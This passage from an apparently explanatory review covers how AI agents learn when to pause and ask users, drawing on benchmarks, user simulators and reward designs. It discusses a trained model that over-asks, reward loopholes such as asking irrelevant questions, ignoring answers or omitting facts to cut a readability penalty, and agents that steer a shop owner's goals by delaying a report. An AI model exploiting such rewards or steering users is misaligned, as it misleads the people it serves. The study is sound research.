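Models have trouble both knowing what the user now wants and acting on it. After two switches, GPT 5.1 correctly stated the user's current goal in 82% of cases, compared with 96% after two revisions. On database tasks with two switches, GPT 5.5's score rose from 65% to 75% when each message included a correct summary of the current request, but remained below the 80% for a single request. Leftovers from the old task apparently interfered even when the model was given the right goal. When an agent pauses and the user gives it a new goal, it should therefore restate that goal to the user, then check the finished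 work against it for remnants of the old one.

Other tests show similar mistakes. Chen and colleagues describe agents that get a clear answer and then forget an earlier requirement, or ask several questions at once and mix up the replies. Pu and colleagues' judge found that agents misread replies in 8% to 30% of the runs where they asked questions, depending on the model.

In Tack and colleagues' test, users announce their changes according to a script, whatever the agent has found, so the agent never has to notice that a result might matter to the user or decide to stop. The test cleanly measures whether an agent acts on new instructions, but a model could score 100% and still never tell the shop owner about the competitor.

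### Can a program stand in for the user?

All of these tests use a program as the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) checked how well such programs predict an agent's results with people, using the shop tasks from τ-Bench, the customer service test. GPT-4o first played both agent and customer five times on each task. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each played the customer in four of them, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

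The agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. But when the tasks were grouped by difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent had succeeded three times out of five with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Chance may explain part of this second difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 31% on a task would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time.

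The choice of simulator also affects the results. With the same agent on all 115 shop tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point gap between agents in different papers could therefore come entirely from their simulated users. Chen and colleagues limit their simulated user to a short list of answers, and their results varied less, from 39.2% to 44.5% across three simulators.

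Simulated customers also behave differently from people:

| | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's messages with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| Customer's messages with polite phrases | 39.2% | 19.9% |
| Failures caused by the agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failures caused by the customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |

The last two rows come from 45 failed conversations of each kind, which the researchers classified by hand. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group.

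A larger study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, supports the same conclusion. They had 451 people play the customer in all 165 τ-Bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Simulators gave more information at once and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

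Agents that pause often score too well in tests where the simulated users are more cooperative than real ones. In the earlier choice between discounts and advertising, pressing ahead was worth 8, and pausing was worth 9 if the owner's answer always led to the right plan. If real owners answer in a hurry and only 85% of their answers lead to the right plan, pausing is worth 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5. Pausing would then score higher than pressing ahead in a test with a simulated owner whose answers always led to the right plan, but lower in a test with real owners.

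Making simulators more lifelike is hard. When Zhou and colleagues told one to imitate the human habits they had found, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. They suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking holds. That is a sensible compromise, but people in both studies were acting out assigned goals and had no real stake in the outcome, so these studies can't show how often an unexpected result changes what a person wants.

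### A direct test with matched tasks

*ACCORD* comes closest to testing what happens when a result changes the user's goal. It compares itself with six other tests in which agents talk to users, and none of the six includes triggered preferences. But *ACCORD* has no penalty for sending messages and no comparison users who learn the same fact and don't care, so an agent can only gain by mentioning every detail it finds.

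A more direct test would use matched tasks. Two shop owners with the same records send the same request, and the agent finds the same competitor for both. Both owners wanted discounts at the start, but after hearing about the competitor, only one still does, and the other now wants to hold prices and advertise. An agent could guess correctly on a single task by luck, but these two look identical until it pauses, so the same guess can't be right for both owners.

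The test also needs pairs in which the agent doesn't need to pause. In one, each owner has already written an email saying what to do about a competitor, and the agent can find it in the files. In another, the cause is a misplaced decimal point, which both owners want corrected.

An agent's score is its loss compared with an agent that knows which owner it is working for and so never has to pause. As before, the right result is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, a pause subtracts 1, and redoing a plan subtracts 3. The table shows the average loss per task for five simple agents, of which only the last reads the emails.

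| Agent | Competitor, no email | Competitor, email | Pricing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pauses, always plans discounts for a competitor | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pauses after every result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pauses only when the work is finished | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Pauses after every result but ignores the answer | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Reads the emails and pauses only if the choice is still open | 1 | 0 | 0 |

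The test scores all three abilities in one unit. Ask-F1 would give the same score to an agent that pauses after every result, one that pauses at the end, and one that ignores the answer, if all three asked the same question. In this test, their losses on the competitor tasks without an email are 1, 2.5 and 6 respectively.

Even a perfect agent can't avoid every loss. Without an email, it loses at least 1 when half of the owners change their goal. If only 5% did, pressing ahead would lose 0.5 on average, so it would be better than pausing. The tester should therefore vary the share of owners who change their goal and give the agent some evidence of it, such as records of how earlier owners reacted to similar news. Otherwise the test rewards agents for guessing how the tester mixed the tasks. The tester should also report how much each agent's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss.

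Programs can play the owners in this test if they react reliably to any clear description of the competitor, but measuring how often real goals change requires people with their own tasks, such as planning their next holiday. The tester could randomly assign one group to agents that pause at an important result and another to agents that press ahead, then compare how much work each group wants redone. Nobody can be in both groups, so this gives only an average loss. A third group could get a plain, standard report at the same moment as the first. If the first and third groups choose different plans, the agent's way of presenting the result has influenced what people want.

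## How to train an agent to pause well

Developers mostly train agents in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate example conversations. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and a program makes the actions that led to a high reward more likely. Both methods require someone to define a good pause. The *Model Spec* (2025), which outlines how OpenAI intends its models to behave, sets the goal of models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. To train for a goal like that, a developer has to turn it into examples or rewards for particular choices, such as whether to write the discount plan or ask the web shop owner about it first.

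### Why a useful pause earns little credit

A common form of reinforcement learning rewards single replies. A person, or a model trained on people's judgments, compares several replies to the same message, and the better ones get higher rewards. In the earlier example, the agent is 80% sure that the owner wants discounts. It could reply with a polished discount plan, worth 8 on average, or with a question, which leads to a total of 9. But a rater who looks only at that reply may score the question near 0, because it hasn't delivered anything yet.

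A reward for the finished task reflects the effect of the owner's answer, but it is a weak signal for learning when to pause. Many training tasks come with complete instructions, so asking can't improve the result. Where something is missing, the agent's guess is often right, and in 80% of cases here pausing and pressing ahead produce the same plan. In the other 20%, pausing saves the task, but the reward is one number for the whole run, so an arithmetic mistake on page 30 can lose the reward even when the agent paused correctly. And unless the reward includes a penalty for pausing, the agent loses nothing by asking needless questions.

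### Looking ahead over simulated conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. After each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns. The program does this three times and averages the results:

reward for a reply = E[R(conversation so far, the reply, simulated continuation)].

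The reward R is the sum of a score for how well the result matches the user's goal, a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, and a language model's rating of the interaction.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A is a complete program that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. Reply B asks which tool and settings the user prefers. A judge of helpfulness favoured A. Both replies scored 0 on a test of correctness, because A was wrong and B contained no program. The look-ahead reward was clearly higher for B, because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

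Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on simulated conversations about documents, code and mathematics. The last row of the table is for the most interactive of the four versions they trained.

| | Documents (similarity to the target text) | Coding problems solved | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
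| Trained with look-ahead rewards | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Training gives consistent but modest gains over telling the model to ask. In mathematics, the difference is eight problems out of 200. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model.

The trained model also asked too many questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. The reward may be partly responsible, because the interactivity rubric gives the top score to an assistant that asks all relevant questions, so a question can score well whether or not the answer improves the result. Some participants in the study complained that the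 assistant asked for things they had already told it.

Looking ahead is harder in a long task. Two turns of the sales task can include hours of work, and the program would have to simulate them three times for every candidate reply.

### Paired examples of knowing enough

An agent that asks questions also has to learn when to stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, based on 1,233 diagnosis problems. A second model tried to diagnose the patient after each answer, which showed how much the conversation had revealed so far.

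Ordinary fine-tuning on these conversations taught the model a shortcut. It became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Liu and colleagues therefore built pairs of conversations:

1. They found a point where one question and answer raised the rate of correct diagnoses by at least 50%, and labelled it "stop".
2. They replaced only that last question and answer with another pair, chosen so that the rate stayed below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
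3. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the model learned to produce the explanation before deciding.

The two conversations in a pair are equally long, so the model can't use length to work out which label is right. After training on such pairs, a model with 3 billion parameters became most likely to stop where the diagnosis suddenly became clear. It also beat the rule of always stopping after the same number of questions. Its lead was smaller on skin diseases, which the training data didn't focus on, but the original model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning both did worse than the rule there.

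The pairs helped more than the explanations. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to sort 102 conversations into "stop" and "continue", the model trained on pairs alone was right 85% of the time, and the one that also wrote explanations was right only 66% of the time. They still argue that explanations help the model generalize, because a simple classifier using the models' internal states did better with the model that wrote explanations (77% against 65%). But that comparison used only about 30 test conversations, so the difference could easily be chance.

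The same method could teach an agent when to pause. In one log, the sales agent finds that a competitor charges 10% less, so the right label is "pause". In an otherwise identical log, it finds that the competitor's low prices were a one-day sale that ended before March, so the right label is "continue". A model that has learned to pause after a certain number of steps, or whenever it reads the word "competitor", will get one of them wrong.

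### A price for each request

Labels like these treat every mistake as equally bad. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead give the agent a reward of 1 for a successful task and a penalty of r for each request for help. Their agent follows instructions in a simulated house, where people give vague hints and may move the objects it is looking for. When it asks for help, a better-trained model chooses the next action.

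Their method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the training tasks while a program triggers help at random, at rates from never to always. This shows where each situation tends to lead with and without help.
2. A model learns to estimate the probability of success from each situation.
3. For a given price, a program works out the best time to ask, using the recorded situations.
4. The program raises or lowers the price until the expected number of requests fits the budget.
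5. A model learns to imitate the resulting decisions, so that it can handle new situations.

In step 3, the agent should ask if

extra chance of success > r × extra requests it expects to make.

This is the pause rule, except that the right-hand side also includes later requests. Suppose each request carries a penalty of 0.1 and help now would raise the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. A single request is worthwhile, because the gain of 0.2 is more than 0.1. But if it usually leads to another two requests, the total penalty is 0.3 and the agent should carry on alone. An early pause can also prevent later ones, which makes it more worthwhile.

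These are the results on the harder kind of task:

| When the agent asks | Requests per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30.0% |
| At random | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| When success looks unlikely | 1.0 | 42.5% |
| When the trained model decides | 1.0 | 62.5% |
| At every step | 7.8 | 67.5% |

The gap between the last two rows is only two tasks out of 40. In the third row, asking for help when success looked unlikely worked no better than asking at random, because help often got the agent out of trouble for just one step. The agent then took over again, got stuck in the same place and asked once more. An agent that pauses whenever its confidence drops could annoy a shop owner by repeatedly asking for help with the same problem.

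Changing the penalty for asking for help takes only minutes, because steps 3 and 4 are quick and reuse the recorded data, so a developer could train versions for users who mind interruptions more or less. But the helper in these experiments was always available and never got tired. It was also better at the task than the agent, whereas a user's main advantage is knowing what they want.

### Rewarding the task and the conversation together

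Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, add up three rewards: for completing the task, for asking questions that take the user little effort to answer, and for respecting how the user likes to communicate. They took precise requests about software and web research and had a language model make them vague. The software requests shrank from 194 words to 11 on average. A simulated user answered the agent's questions using the precise version.

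The reward for effort depends on where the answer is:

- If the precise request contains every answer the agent asks for, the agent earns a bonus of 0.05.
- Each question the user can't answer subtracts 0.1.
- Each question that would require the user to do extra work, such as inspecting code, subtracts 0.5.

Each simulated user also had one of 12 preferences, such as short questions, multiple-choice questions or no questions. Another eight preferences appeared only in the test. The next table shows the scores of a 36-billion-parameter model on a scale from 0 to 100. The effort score is the share of sessions that stayed easy for the user. A session also counts as a failure on this score if the agent gives a wrong solution without asking any questions.

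| | Task | Effort | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding the code to change** | | | |
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| **Web research** | | | |
| Before training | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task reward only | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| All three rewards | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

Training on the task alone made the model worse at respecting preferences. Adding the other two rewards fixed this with almost no loss in task performance. The model also learned to tell vague requests from precise ones. The share of sessions in which it asked a question rose from 50% to 100% on vague software requests and stayed low on precise ones.

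A drawback of the penalties is that the model also asks fewer good questions. In a preliminary experiment without penalties or the bonus, it asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 2.39 were good. With the penalties and the bonus, it asked 1.10, of which 1.02 were good. The share of good questions rose from 51% to 93%, but their number fell by more than half. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the answers to the unasked questions would have changed the work.

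Reactions were mixed in a study with 33 programmers. The trained model got an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. In 79% of sessions, participants thought the number of questions it asked was about right, but some found its questions excessive or too general. It solved only 71% of the problems, one percentage point more than before training.

The effort reward has a more serious flaw for contingent preferences, because it would train the agent not to make the pauses that no early question can replace. Suppose the sales agent tells the owner about the competitor and asks what they want to do now. The original request doesn't contain the answer, because the owner hadn't formed a view when writing it. Under the rules above, this question earns a penalty of 0.1 or 0.5, while asking about the minimum margin earns the bonus.

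### When normalizing rewards hides the stakes

The way a training program processes rewards can also undo a sensible pause cost. Sun and colleagues use a version of GRPO, a common method that runs each task several times and compares the runs. It turns the reward R of each run into an *advantage*,

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely.

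Suppose the agent runs the sales task eight times for the same owner, pausing in four runs and pressing ahead with discounts in the other four. The usual scoring gives these rewards and advantages:

| The owner wants | R if it pauses | R if it presses ahead | A if it pauses | A if it presses ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts (80% of owners) | 9 | 10 | −1 | +1 |
| Advertising (20% of owners) | 9 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

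Dividing by the standard deviation gives a loss of 1 the same weight as a gain of 9. The average advantage of pausing becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so training pushes the agent to press ahead, even though pausing is worth 9 and pressing ahead only 8. In effect, the agent learns to pause only if its guess is wrong more than half the time.

One simple remedy is to skip the division, which makes the average advantage of pausing +0.5. Another is to put owners with different goals into the same group, so that the program divides all their rewards by the same number.

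### Learning from real interventions

A developer can record when people step in instead of inventing a reward. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces *CowCorpus*, a set of 400 sessions in which 20 people did web tasks with an agent. Half of the tasks were standard ones, such as finding a flight within a budget, and participants chose the rest. They could stop the agent at any point, take over and hand control back.

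People intervened to correct mistakes, to help with awkward web pages and to state preferences. Some participants said they hadn't specified a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent heading for one they didn't want. Guo and colleagues also found four styles of intervention: some people rarely stepped in, some did so often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves.

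They then trained models to predict, before each agent step, whether the person would intervene. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall for interventions. The timing score increases when a model predicts the exact step and decreases for false alarms before it.

| | Correct steps | F1 for interventions | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predict an intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
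| Always predict one | 14.7% | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 23.1% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1% | 28.6% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 26.4% | 18.7% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 30.2% | 30.3% |

The reported improvements of 61.4% to 63.4% are percentage-point gains in the share of correct steps. The lower figure is Gemma's rise from 23.9% to 85.3%, but a program that never predicts an intervention also gets 85.3%. On the two measures that reward finding interventions, the trained model scores only slightly higher than the commercial ones. The test had 251 steps, about 37 of them interventions, so this small lead is weak evidence that the trained model is better.

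Guo and colleagues also built an agent that stopped only when a trained model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original agent. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the original, so part of the difference may come from comparing different people.

An agent trained to predict interventions will also miss some of the pauses it should make. The shop owner can't step in over a competitor that only the agent has seen, so the records would label that moment "continue". Guo and colleagues left out people who hardly ever stepped in, because their sessions had no interventions to predict. An agent that learned from those people would never pause, even if they would have welcomed a question.

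### A reward for relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues used their test, HiL-Bench, to train an agent as well. They took Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained one copy on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. The agent received

- 0.3 for each question that targets a new blocker (a gap that prevents a correct solution),
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one, and
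- at the end, the share of the blockers it had found.

On 30 new tasks of the same kind, each copy found more blockers, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Each improved less on the kind of task it had not trained on, but still improved. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing what it can't resolve alone. That is plausible, since a model that had merely learned to ask more would probably have asked more irrelevant questions. But both kinds of task use the same question tool and the same program in place of the user, and every task contains blockers. A better test would include tasks with nothing to ask about.

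The reward implies a threshold for asking. If a question has probability p of targeting a new blocker, its expected step reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1.

This is positive when p is above 25%. The final reward lowers the threshold. In a task with four blockers, finding one more adds 0.25 to that reward, so the agent gains from asking when 0.65p is above 0.1, or p is above about 15%.

Written as 0.4p − 0.1, the step reward subtracts 0.1 for every question and adds 0.4 for every blocker found. The pause rule has the same form, except that it adds the loss the answer prevents instead of a fixed 0.4. The step reward therefore gives the right threshold only if the loss prevented by filling each gap is exactly four times the loss from asking.

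In the sales task, gaps differ far more than that. The table uses invented losses and counts a pause as a loss of 1. The last column shows what the reward for a relevant question would have to be to produce the right threshold, if an irrelevant question still subtracts 0.1.

| What the gap affects | Loss if the agent doesn't ask | Ask if p is above | Reward for a relevant question |
|---|---|---|---|
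| File format of the report | 2 | 50% | +0.1 |
| Choice between two similar advertising slots | 4 | 25% | +0.3 |
| Discounts or advertising | 10 | 10% | +0.9 |
| A contract the shop can't cancel | 50 | 2% | +4.9 |

An agent trained on the step reward alone will ask when it sees a 30% chance of a gap in the file format, though it shouldn't. It will also sign the contract without asking when it sees a 10% chance that the owner would object, which loses 5 on average to save 1.

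The stakes vary less within HiL-Bench, but even there, the reward gives no credit for solving the task. An agent that finds all four blockers with four questions earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2, even if it ignores the answers. If it also asks 12 irrelevant questions, it earns 1.0, which is still more than the 0.55 an agent earns for finding one blocker with one question.

To set the rewards in the last column, a trainer has to know how much each gap matters. One way to find out is to run the task with a wrong guess for one gap and the right answers for the others, then measure how much value is lost. This also shows which gaps the agent can safely fill itself.

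### Training for goals that depend on results

The simulated users in these experiments have fixed answers. Wu and colleagues give each user a target document or problem, Sun and colleagues give a precise request, and Trinh and colleagues give a list of blockers with one answer each. Training an agent to handle preferences that depend on intermediate results requires users who respond to what the agent finds.

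A trainer could give each simulated owner a starting goal and a hidden rule for how that goal changes. As in the matched test tasks, only some owners would drop discounts after hearing about the competitor. The program playing the owner must not know about the competitor until the agent mentions it. Otherwise, the owner might ask for longer returns on the first morning, and the agent would learn that early questions are enough. Owners who react differently to the same news should also be in the same training group, for the reason given above.

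Training needs to include a penalty for each pause. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty that depends on the question. Every question adds 1, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if it is avoidable, for example because the answer is already in the conversation. A language model judges both. When two conversations had the same number of questions, people agreed with this measure in 75% of the cases where they saw a difference in effort.

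Zhang and colleagues used the measure to compare prompted agents in customer service and shopping, but a trainer could subtract it from the reward. When they limited agents to between one and three questions, the total charge fell by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score without a limit. For the sales agent, a charge is safer than a strict limit, because an agent allowed only one question could use it on the file format and be unable to ask about the competitor two hours later. But a charge for difficult reading is also risky, because the agent could lower it by leaving out facts that the owner needs.

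The training tasks must also include many in which pressing ahead is right, or the model may end up like Wu and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues used one precise request for every 12 vague ones, and their model learned to tell them apart, but a precise request is easy to recognize from its length. Harder cases seem to need a pause but don't, such as the test tasks in which the decision about a competitor is already in an old email.

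How often simulated owners change their goals matters in training as well as in testing. If half of them change their minds but only 5% of real owners do, the agent will learn to pause where it should press ahead. Records of real sessions, such as CowCorpus, could help set a realistic rate, as long as someone also asks the users about results they never saw.

Finally, training must not reward the agent for steering the user's goals. In the loyalty club example, the owner rated the club at 9 after seeing a prototype, but at 4 after seeing a rough draft. Looking ahead doesn't solve this, because a simulation that ends with a happy owner still rewards showing the prototype. But the trainer can restart a simulated owner, unlike a real one. In a second run, a separate program shows the same owner a plain report and rough sketches of each option. The trainer records what the owner then wants and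 uses that goal to score the agent's work in the first run. Launching the club now scores 4 and phone advice scores 8, so the agent gains nothing by holding back its report until the prototype is ready.

This protection depends on how closely the simulated owner matches real ones. If the language model playing the owner reacts the same way to a draft as to a prototype, but real owners don't, the training can't detect the steering. The earlier test with real users, which compares the agent's own report with a plain one, can reveal this mismatch. If the two groups of real users differ in their choices more than the simulated owners do, the simulation needs correcting before the agent trains on it again.
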